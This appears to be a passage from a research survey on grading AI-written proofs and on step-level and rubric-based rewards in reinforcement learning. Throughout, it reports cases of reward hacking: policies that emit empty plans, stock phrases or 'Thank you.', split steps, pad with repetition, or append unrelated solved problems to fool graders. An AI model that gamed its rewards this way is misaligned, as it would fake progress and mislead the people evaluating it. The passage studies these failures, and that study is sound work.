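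The team also concludes that stricter instructions hardly help, since GPT-5.2 Pro's marks correlated with the experts' about equally under both rubrics (0.69 and 0.67). But the experts marked only by the first rubric. A grader that followed the stricter one would have given marks further from theirs, so the correlations can't show whether GPT-5.2 Pro followed it. GPT-5.2 Pro also drafted the rubrics that the experts then revised, which may have given it an advantage over the other graders.

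The experts weren't always strict either. For one research-level problem, a model found the right paper and gave a plausible summary of it without explaining the main idea. The expert wrote that this should not be considered a proof but gave it 0.5 for the difficulty of the task: "given how hard this problem is, I think the model deserves points."

### How often newer graders reject a wrong proof

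In July 2026, Kong, Wu and colleagues (*AdvancedMathBench*, 2026) asked 11 newer models to judge 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level as valid or invalid and to give their reasons. Experts had marked every error in the proofs and separated the fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix.

The models rejected between 38% and 74% of the invalid proofs. The share falls further if a rejection counts only when the model's reasons match the experts' analysis:

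| Grader | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for a sound reason | Valid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (maximum effort) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 50.8% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 39.1% | 94.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 96.4% |

These rates are for hard cases. The researchers kept proofs on which another model's repeated verdicts disagreed and discarded the easier ones, so a grader would make fewer mistakes on an ordinary set of proofs.

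A model that writes good proofs can still be a poor judge of them. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote correct proofs for 59% of the undergraduate problems, more than any model except GPT-5.5, but it accepted 62% of the invalid proofs it judged. GPT-5.5 made few reasoning errors in its own proofs, but two thirds of the invalid proofs it accepted failed because of such errors. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly all because it treated a conventional omission or a choice of notation as a serious error.

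Under the earlier inequality for disguised failures, an honest unfinished proof has to earn more than the grader's miss rate to outscore a bluff on average, if a flaw that the grader finds earns 0. On these figures, that means more than 0.27 points with GPT-5.5 as the grader and more than 0.62 with Claude Opus 4.8, which is a lot for an unfinished proof. The calculation assumes that bluffs are as hard to detect as the unintentional errors in this test.

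Kong and colleagues also trained their own grader, which did better. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert annotations, rewarding it for matching the experts' analysis as well as their verdict. Most of the annotated proofs were wrong, and a model trained on them alone learned to reject too many proofs, so the team added about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired using the experts' corrections. The finished grader reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes all eight times.

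On 94 proofs held out of training, the trained grader rejected 85% of the invalid ones and accepted 79% of the valid ones. GPT-5.5 rejected 80% and accepted 63%, while the starting model rejected 52% and accepted 76%. If a grader caught 85% of bluffs, an honest unfinished proof would need just over 0.15 points to beat a bluff. However, the sample is small, and some of the proofs may be for problems that also appeared in the grader's training.

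All of these graders marked proofs by AI models. On students' work, AI graders can be too harsh instead. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help - and Hurt - Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses*, had OpenAI's o3-mini mark 30 students' answers to a five-part question in a computer science course. Its choice of rubric item for the quality of the solution matched that of graduate assistants 67% of the time, while graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other 87% of the time. Where the model disagreed with the assistants, it was often harsher. It required steps that the course allowed students to skip, and it sometimes marked down a sound approach because it differed from the instructor's.

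That puts the burden of proof on the student, which many physics teachers were unwilling to do. Students leave steps out, while models asked for a complete proof usually write something for every step. A grader that looks for explicit reasoning would therefore be hard on students and easy on models. This is only a guess from one course and one small model, but it would explain why the same kind of grader can look too strict in one study and too lenient in another.

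### Right answers without a derivation

If graders are this unreliable about steps, a developer might want to score only the final answer. This works for many problems in mathematics and science, but not for most proofs, which have no final answer to check.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (August 2026), Ren, Zhai and colleagues audited 3,528 solutions by 11 models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for solutions that replace the essential step with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula from memory or trying values until one fits. GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference, used such shortcuts in 44.1% of its correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest share, 8.2%. GPT-5.5 got 48.1% of the answers right, but only 38.0% with a derivation that passed the audit.

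When the n⁵ − n problem asks for the largest number that divides the expression for every n, a model can get full marks by checking two cases. For n = 2 the expression is 30, and for n = 3 it is 240, a multiple of 30. A model that stops there and answers 30 has shown nothing about any other n. One model in the audit was open about its approach and wrote, "I will bet on a small solution I missed".

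Some cases are less clear. One problem gave a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes that multiply to give it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so six consecutive primes with the right product must be the answer. The solution is complete, and a contest judge might well give it full marks. The audit therefore counts some answers that are justified in an unintended way together with answers that have no support.

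The percentages are also less certain than they look. The auditor was a panel of three AI models, which agreed with experts on about 75% of a sample of 300 solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. These errors don't support Ren and colleagues' conclusion that all their reported rates are lower bounds. At those error rates, false alarms outnumber misses whenever the true share of shortcuts is below about 30%, and the reported share is below 30% for every model except GPT-4.1. The false alarm rate must vary, though, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems. It is safer to treat the figures as rough estimates that could be too high or too low.

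The team also told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and let them say when they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. With the strictest instructions, the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems, and their accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the drop in accuracy therefore came from answers that the panel flagged, and the rest came from losing good solutions. Answer-only scoring would give the more candid models a score 8 points lower.

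Removing credit for steps would still leave some credit for appearances, because a lucky guess would get full marks. It would also give a sound derivation that stops one step short the same zero as nonsense.

A stricter alternative is to have a grader read the whole proof and pass or fail it. This relies on telling complete solutions from incomplete ones, the task Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the RefGrader tests. But it loses information, as Ma and colleagues found when they had graders pick the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. A simple pass-or-fail grader picked proofs that experts marked at 2.48 out of 7 on average. ProofGrader's picks averaged 4.14, and the best possible choice would have averaged 4.62. ProofGrader also had a marking scheme and five attempts at each mark, so its advantage can't be attributed to the finer scale alone.

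A proof from the 2025 IMO shows part of the reason. It contained one incorrect inequality and one false side claim. Experts gave it 6 out of 7, but a pass-or-fail grader gave it zero, the same mark a blank page would get.

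## Training experiments that reward each reasoning step

A grader that scores every step can treat a proof with a false inequality more fairly, by taking points off only for that step. The scores also show a learner where it went wrong. Scoring each step works well for choosing the best of many finished solutions. It has worked much less reliably in training, because a policy trained on step scores can start to write whatever kind of step scores well.

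### Choosing among finished solutions

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared step labels with final-answer checks on grade-school maths. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the solution could no longer succeed without undoing that step. Every earlier step was labelled "correct", and the marked step and all later ones were labelled "incorrect".

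The team trained a process reward model on these labels and a second reward model only on whether final answers were right. To train a policy with the process reward model, they had the policy propose 96 versions of each next step, kept the highest-scoring one, and taught the policy to imitate the resulting solutions. With the second reward model, they instead picked the highest-scoring of 96 complete solutions.

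The two policies performed almost equally well. The policy trained on step scores got 12.9% of final answers wrong, and 3.8% of its right answers contained a faulty step. The other policy's figures were 12.7% and 3.4%. A policy trained only on final-answer checks, with no reward model and no human-written solutions to imitate, did much worse (23.5% and 19.8%). Surprisingly, the scores from the reward model trained on final answers matched the annotators' step labels more closely than they matched the final-answer labels used to train it.

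Training didn't collapse in these experiments, perhaps because each step was compared only with other versions of the same step. A policy couldn't raise its total reward by writing more steps.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder competition problems and far more labels, about 800,000 across 75,000 solutions. OpenAI had annotators mark each step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. The team mostly showed annotators "convincing" failures, which were solutions with a wrong final answer that the current process reward model rated highly. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so the labels covered the cases where it rated apparent progress as real progress.

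A solution's score was the product of the estimated probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60. If one of the ten drops to 0.10, the score falls to 0.06, even with the other nine still at 0.95. When the process reward model chose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, its choice was right for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions each, its choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

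Lightman's team deliberately didn't use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. All the solutions were therefore genuine attempts, and the process reward model never had to score a blank page or a plan without a calculation. With reinforcement learning, the solutions are no longer guaranteed to be genuine attempts.

### Adding up the scores

DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts when it trained R1. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in *Stop Summation* and found that step scores are combined differently in selection and training. Researchers usually select solutions by their weakest step. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), for example, the best of eight solutions is the one whose lowest step score is highest. Reinforcement learning normally adds rewards up, so each step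 gets credit for its own score plus the scores of all later steps.

Cheng's team trained a process reward model on Lightman's published labels and used it to train three Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 competition problems. When the team summed the step scores, training of the 7-billion-parameter maths model collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Adding outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

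The paper goes through one answer from training. The problem is to rotate the complex number 2 + √2 − (3 + 3√2)i by 45 degrees counterclockwise around 2 − 3i. The policy's answer has nine steps. The first three introduce the approach and the other six carry it out. The step scores below follow from the differences between successive summed credits, and the last column shows the alternative that Cheng and colleagues propose:

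| Step | Part of the answer | Step score | Credit, summed | Credit, based on the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | Plan | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Plan | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | Solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | Solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
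| 9 | Solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With summed credit, the update makes the three planning steps more likely and all six solution steps less likely, including steps 4 and 6, which scored well individually. If the answer had stopped after the plan, its total would have been 0.97 + 0.75 + 0.99 = 2.71, higher than the full answer's 2.54.

Policies trained this way learned to write a plan and stop. When asked for the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which is 12, one policy wrote seven steps with headings, about rewriting the terms with identities, combining constants and exploring relationships between the angles. The last heading was "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value", but the response did not give a value.

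Cheng and colleagues say that some steps in the rotation example are incorrect and that the process reward model was right to mark them down, but the printed arithmetic and the final answer, 6 − 5i, are correct. If the printed version is accurate, the negative scores were mistakes, and summing them encouraged the model to write the introduction and leave out a correct solution. The calculation of credit is the same whether or not the scores were mistaken.

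### Taking the lowest score

The proposed method, called PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. Step 7 has the lowest score in the example, −0.70, so steps 1 to 7 would each get −0.70 for leading there, and steps 8 and 9 would get nothing. In practice, PURE uses a smooth version that multiplies each step score r by a weight

exp(−r/T) ÷ (sum of exp(−r/T) over all steps)

and then adds up the results as usual. Low scores get the most weight, and the smaller T is, the closer the result is to the true minimum. The table uses T = 1, while the main training runs used 0.1. All nine steps become less likely, as they would if an outcome reward had marked the whole answer wrong, and the biggest reduction is at step 5, the first with a negative score.

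To see what the minimum does and doesn't fix, take the proof that n⁵ − n is a multiple of 30. A plan for it might read, "We factor the expression. We treat 2, 3 and 5 separately. We combine the results." It proves nothing, but it contains no mistake either. With invented scores:

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in three sentences | three at 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Same plan in nine sentences | nine at 0.9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
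| Attempt with one wrong step | five at 0.8, one at −0.6 | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| Complete proof | six at 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

Summing the step scores ranks the padded plan above the complete proof. Taking the minimum instead removes the benefit of padding, but the plan still ranks above the failed attempt, which contains five sound steps, and in this example even above the complete proof. Each real step is another chance to get a low score, and the plan has very few real steps.

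An outcome reward of 1 for a complete solution would raise the proof's score to 1.8, the highest of the three. The plan would still score higher than the failed attempt, so it would get the higher reward on problems that the policy never solves.

Most of Cheng and colleagues' training problems were not like that. Their 7-billion-parameter maths model solved 71.8% of MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, before this training. Its average on the five benchmarks started at 39.5% and reached 48.3% with outcome rewards alone, 49.3% with step rewards and the minimum, and 53.3% with step rewards plus outcome rewards on 10% of the problems. The runs with step rewards took about 30% as many training steps as the outcome-only run to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

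The combined method's lead is less solid than it looks from the averages, because it comes almost entirely from AMC23, a 40-question test on which the combined method scored 82.5% and the other two each scored 60%. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, all three methods scored between 45.3% and 46.0%. But the combined method also came first on the two other base models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

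Outcome rewards made a clearer difference to stability. Every run that relied on the process reward model alone eventually ended in reward hacking, even with the minimum. In the run the paper plots, this happened at step 270, when the reward rose and accuracy fell sharply. The policy had learned to answer "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. The accuracies above don't show this collapse because they come from the best saved version of each model.

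These answers score well because the process reward model receives only the question and the text so far, so its score can't reflect that nothing will follow. "Thank you." is a bit strange as the opening of a solution, but it contains no mathematical error.

In the main runs, checking final answers on about 800 of the 8,000 problems was enough to prevent this. But when the team doubled the step rewards for one of the models, training collapsed at step 365, four steps after the answer checker first marked long, highly repetitive answers correct. Giving such answers zero reward hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed.

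A small change to the calculation caused another failure. One way of comparing step scores within a group of answers deducted more from answers with more steps. The policy learned to leave out the blank lines that separate steps, so that its whole answer counted as one step. In one case, an answer written as one long step misplaced a corner of a triangle and gave a length as √545, about 23.3, instead of 30.

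### When the policy can't solve the problems

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in the conditions where an empty plan should do best. They used GRPO to train a general model with only 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. The only reward was the score from a process reward model.

The experiments used two process reward models. Skywork's model estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and the reward was its score after the last step. The Qwen developers' model looks for the first error, and the reward was its lowest step score.

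With the Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3 to 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong reasoning. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The two failures have different causes. The Skywork model gave high estimates of success to solutions that failed. The Qwen model's score was arguably correct, since the sentence contains no error, and the mistake was to use the absence of errors as the whole reward. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models are "fluency detectors". That description fits the elaborate solutions better than it fits a single stock phrase.

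The Qwen run would also have had trouble recovering, since GRPO gets no signal from a group of identical answers.

To find out how much of the Skywork reward depended on style, the team took the trained policy's answers to problems from the 2025 AIME and had GPT-4o reword them without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained one, and 0.472 for the trained one's answers after rewording:

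gain from training: 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395
loss from rewording: 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169
share of the gain lost: 0.169 ÷ 0.395 = 43%

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style and call the other 57% the content component. Accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero, so the content component may also have little to do with better reasoning. A reworded solution can still have the same number of steps, the same unnecessary machinery and the same unjustified conclusion, and the process reward model may have rewarded all of these. The undeserved share of the gain could therefore be much larger than the 43% that depended on wording.

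The figure could also overstate the role of style if rewording by GPT-4o lowers the score of almost any solution. In a separate test, rewording ordinary solutions changed their scores by only 0.02 on average, but that test used Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model, while the training run used the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Rewording the untrained policy's answers as well would have been a better comparison.

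A bigger limit is that the policy had almost no correct solutions to learn from. Wen and colleagues' reading experiment had a similar problem because of the missing passages. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that step rewards can do better when the policy already solves many of the problems. *Reward Under Attack* shows how badly step rewards can fail when the policy solves few of them, but it provides little evidence about how often they fail on problems of suitable difficulty.

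### Splitting steps, merging them and changing the subject

Step scores also depend on how a solution is divided into steps, which the policy decides. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model that writes out its reasons, labels each step correct or incorrect, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Its training labels came from votes among 16 separate checks by another AI model, without human labels or an answer key. These labels matched the researchers' own on 89% of 788 steps.

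They then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter maths model with GRPO. One of their rewards combined the two kinds of judgment:

0.4 × (steps marked correct ÷ all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

The verdict is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. The reward and the number of reasoning steps both rose during training. The paper shows two solutions to a problem that asks for the sum of all the number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The policy solved it in 19 reasoning steps at training step 80 and in 39 at training step 270, where remarks such as "Similarly, 97_b is another number in base b" counted as separate steps. Both solutions reach the right answer, 70.

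Splitting steps doesn't raise the score of a correct solution if the process reward model already marks every step correct, but it does raise the score of a failed one. A failed solution with two wrong steps out of 19 scores 0.4 × 17/19 = 0.358. If the policy splits the sound steps until there are 39 in total, it scores 0.4 × 37/39 = 0.379. The difference is only 0.02, but in a group where every attempt fails, nothing else separates the scores, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales even a tiny gap up to the size of a large one.

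Another reward used the step labels to decide which parts of an answer to reinforce. It ignored correct steps in failed solutions and incorrect steps in successful ones. The number of steps again grew, and the process reward model got worse at finding errors as the solutions got longer, so the reward ignored fewer and fewer steps.

A third version, borrowed from earlier work, divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, which reversed the incentive. A correct step in a ten-step solution earned a tenth of a point, while the only step in a one-step solution could earn a full point, so the policy put its whole solution into a single step.

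Using only the final verdict instead of the step scores didn't solve the problem by itself. One question asks how many minutes a woman's morning walk takes at a certain speed, including a coffee stop. The policy correctly found her original speed, 2.5 kilometres an hour, which is part of the solution, but gave 2.5 as its answer instead of 204. It then added an unrelated exercise, multiplying a small matrix by −½, and solved that correctly. The process reward model gave the whole response 1.0. With this trick, rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell to almost zero.

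The fix was to keep the verdict as the only reward and add formatting rules. A response scored zero unless it contained exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. Training then went well, and the policy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained with the answer key. Some of these benchmarks have only 30 questions, but the lead holds when each model gets 16 attempts per question (45.2% against 41.4%).

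This is hardly a step reward any more, because the policy receives one number for the whole answer. The process reward model checks each step internally before it gives a verdict. Its written explanations seem to matter most. On three of the benchmarks, policies averaged 41.1% when the reward model explained its judgment of each step, 34.0% when it only labelled the steps, and 33.5% when it gave a verdict alone.

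Rahman and colleagues also report 44.0% on the same three benchmarks for the method that reinforces only selected steps, so using step labels directly may still be useful. However, the method needed "step penalties", which the paper doesn't define, to stop the growth in length.

### Repetition, and a score tied to the final answer

A model can repeat a sound step even more easily than it can split one. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained policies with two existing kinds of process reward model. Rewards rose quickly while the answers grew repetitive and accuracy fell.

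One example question asks for the sum of the first nine terms of an arithmetic sequence whose fourth and sixth terms add up to 18. The policy correctly found that the middle term is 9, which makes the sum 9 × 9 = 81. But it wrote "9 · 99" instead, started again, repeated the line "Sum of the first 9 terms" several times, and ended in fragments such as "Let9". A correct line is still correct when repeated, so a model that judges each step largely on its own can keep giving it a good score.

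Their alternative, conditional reward modeling, asks a different question about each step. If the solution was still on course before step t, what is the chance h(t) that it goes wrong there and can no longer reach the right answer? The reward is

r(t) = log(1 − h(t))

which is never above zero. Added up over the solution, these rewards equal the logarithm of (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)), the estimated chance that the final answer is right. This is much like the product that Lightman and colleagues used to choose among finished solutions, in a form that a training algorithm can add up.

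Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with a 2% chance of going wrong. Each step scores about −0.02, so the total is −0.20, which corresponds to an 82% chance of success. Adding 20 repetitive sentences with a 1% risk each would lower the total to −0.40, whereas it would raise the total if each sentence earned a positive score.

Zhang and colleagues derive the formula from Ng, Harada and Russell's potential-based shaping theorem, using the logarithm of the chance that the solution is still on course as the potential. A step's reward is then the change in this potential, which closely resembles Setlur and colleagues' measure of progress. But the theorem offers little protection in the runs without outcome rewards, because the shaping bonus is the entire reward and is not taken back when the answer ends. Training therefore maximizes the reward model's estimate of success, which can be wrong.

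The formula also doesn't rule out the empty answer. The highest possible reward is zero, and a single harmless sentence with h close to zero would come very near it. Three close variants did collapse into very short answers. Two of them took the logarithm of ordinary step scores, and the third used 1 − h without the logarithm. All three scored 71.4% on MATH-500, about what Cheng and colleagues had measured for the same base model before training.

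The full version stayed stable and reached 77.8%. The authors attribute this to the link between step rewards and the final outcome, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the variant without the logarithm used the same estimates of h and still failed.

Without outcome rewards, conditional reward modeling averaged 48.5% over the paper's six benchmarks, compared with 42.2% for PURE and 36.9% for an ordinary process reward model. Outcome rewards alone gave 43.7%, and combining them with conditional reward modeling gave 49.7%. These comparisons don't show that a developer can do without known answers, because the reward model had already been trained on solutions labelled by whether their final answers were correct before the policy's training began.

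### What the successful runs share

The successful runs in these three papers all judge the whole answer in some way. PURE checks some final answers, *ScalePRM* uses a verdict on the complete response, and conditional reward modeling estimates the chance that the final answer is right. In all three, the policy gains little or nothing by adding harmless steps. All three report their main results for the same maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could already solve many competition problems. None of them shows that step rewards can teach a model to solve problems it almost always fails, which was the main reason to want partial credit.

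Newer work focuses on making the step labels more reliable. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels produced with the help of the proof checker Lean to train a model that reads proofs in ordinary language. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* uses symbolic chains of reasoning, some containing errors, and labels each step by whether it follows validly from what came before. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models are open to the same kind of gaming that answer checks had removed. It replaces the learned judge with a program that tests whether each step meets the formal requirements of the operation it uses.

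All three projects use rules to label steps, whereas earlier ones relied on someone's opinion of a step or on how often sampled continuations succeeded. Rules should help catch steps that sound fine but don't follow, such as "By the same reasoning, the product is a multiple of 5". But a model trained on rule-based labels can still make mistakes that a policy learns to exploit, and even a perfect check of validity doesn't measure progress. For example, the statement n⁵ − n = n⁵ − n is always valid, so a policy rewarded for each valid step could keep earning reward by repeating it.

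## Training experiments that reward items on a checklist

Rule-based labels need formal steps to check, and medical advice or an account of a research field has none, so developers often score such responses with a rubric. The grader, usually another language model, decides which criteria a response meets, and a formula turns its decisions into a reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use

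reward = (weight of desired items met + weight of faults avoided) ÷ total weight

with the weight of a fault counted as a positive number.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, print a rubric for a question about a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic, with a base deficit (a measure of the missing alkali) of 40. How much sodium bicarbonate should he get in the first 4 hours? The reference answer puts the full requirement at 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but recommends only about 150 at first because rapid overcorrection is risky. Four of the seven items are:

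| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full requirement | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first 4 hours | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 4 |
| Fault: doesn't mention the risks of correcting too fast | −1 |

The weights add up to 15. A response that calculates 780 and recommends 150 without giving a reason scores 10/15, or 0.67. A response that recommends the whole 780 still scores 5/15, or 0.33, for using the formula. Adding a stock sentence about the risks of rapid correction avoids the fault and raises that score to 0.40. If a lenient grader also accepts the sentence as the explanation of a partial correction, the score rises to 0.67, the same as for the response with the right dose.

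The item listed as a fault is an omission, so the way to avoid it is to write more.

### What training on rubrics gained

Gunjal's team used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, averaging 7.5 items per question. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than one trained with a grader that rated each response from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, its relative gain was 7%.

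Some of this gain comes from the reference answers. In a second HealthBench experiment, training with the plain rating led to a score of 23.9%. Letting the grader compare each response with a reference answer raised that to 31.7%, and a rubric written from the reference answer raised it to 35.9%. In the best method, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10 instead of adding up points.

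GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, supplied the training rewards and also scored the HealthBench results, so a policy that had learned to write answers that this model scores highly would do better on both, even if its answers were no better. This is mostly not a problem for GPQA, whose questions have known answers, but the gain there was much smaller.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, compared partial credit directly with all-or-nothing rewards. They trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, such as a request for several hikes in a set order and format. One reward was 1 if the response met every criterion and 0 otherwise. Another was the fraction of criteria met, and a third was the average of the two. The table gives the percentage of test responses that met every criterion:

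| Reward | Single requests | Long conversations | Standing instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction of criteria | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

(The paper prints 55.7 as the last average, but that is the figure for single requests, and the three parts average 52.8.)

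Partial credit did worse overall than the all-or-nothing reward and left the model worse at single requests than before training. However, the test counts only perfect responses, which favours the all-or-nothing reward. Partial credit did best on long conversations, and the paper doesn't explain why. Maverick already met every criterion on about half of the test prompts, so the all-or-nothing reward had plenty of successes to reinforce. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a model almost never meets every criterion.

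### Credits that stronger graders reject

Mahmoud and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested how much of the rise in a rubric score during training reflects real improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics but played no part in training.

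Every 25 training steps, the team took the policy's responses to 300 test questions and picked out the criteria that the training grader credited now but not at the previous check. The team then calculated what share of these new credits, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Subject and grader | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
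| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Part of the rise could happen even if the policy learned nothing about its grader. Suppose the weak grader wrongly credits 5 new criteria at every check, while the number of new criteria the policy really meets falls from 8 to 3. The rejected share then rises from 38% (5/13) to 63% (5/8). But Mahmoud and colleagues report that the number of false credits also grew during training, and that the quality of the responses eventually declined.

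In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, while the training grader's score kept climbing. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. This drop erased about a fifth of the gain, though the paper says a quarter. The run with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Training with the weak grader still improved the model overall, but the grader's scores did not show that the improvement had stopped. Rejected credits grew similarly for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

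*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper decline with a newer 8-billion-parameter policy and the same weak grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the responses independently, and the score it gave on science questions fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% within 600 steps. By then every response ran to the length limit, and most of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists. The replication isn't fully independent, because both teams were at the data company Scale AI and used rubrics from the same collection.

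Mahmoud's team also gave the untrained model the medical rubric along with the question. The panel scored these responses at 0.75, about twice the best score the model reached without seeing the rubric after training with the weak grader. The untrained model could already write most of the content the rubric rewarded. It mainly needed to learn to include that content unprompted, which a model can do without getting any better at medicine.

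The panel agreed with medical experts hardly more than the strong grader did. On a measure where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5, the strong grader 80.2 and the weak grader 76.3. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rejection rates lower bounds because a rejection needs all three votes, but the three models may make the same mistakes, in which case some of the rejected credits were deserved. The team also trained each configuration only once, so it can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

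### How a grader credits what isn't there

For each of the 53,447 false credits in the four runs, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence on why the training grader had gone wrong, and a smaller model sorted these sentences into three groups.

In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of the criterion. For example, if a criterion asks for a dose and the reason for it, the grader might give full credit for the dose alone. The grader had explicit instructions to refuse credit unless the response met every part. Each criterion is worth all of its points or none, so when the grader accepts a partial answer, it gives full points for that criterion to a response that should earn none.

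In another 34.6%, the grader credited something the response never stated. It inferred a missing claim from the context, or accepted a recommendation without the explanation the criterion required. Physics teaching assistants did much the same when they found justified principles in a solution with no words.

The remaining 29.4% were loose matches, where the response was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea but didn't make the specific claim. For example, a grader might accept any sensible remark about bicarbonate dosing in place of "about 150 mEq over the first 4 hours".

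The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the mistakes reflect basic limits of checking rubrics. The wording of the criteria could also be responsible, because both graders used the same rubrics and instructions. When a criterion joins two requirements with "and", it can lead any model to give credit for meeting only one.

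### When the rubric prefers the worse response

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a response that has got worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained under the strong medical grader on 500 questions. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged the responses without a rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without a rubric, from 1 to 7, were:

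| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

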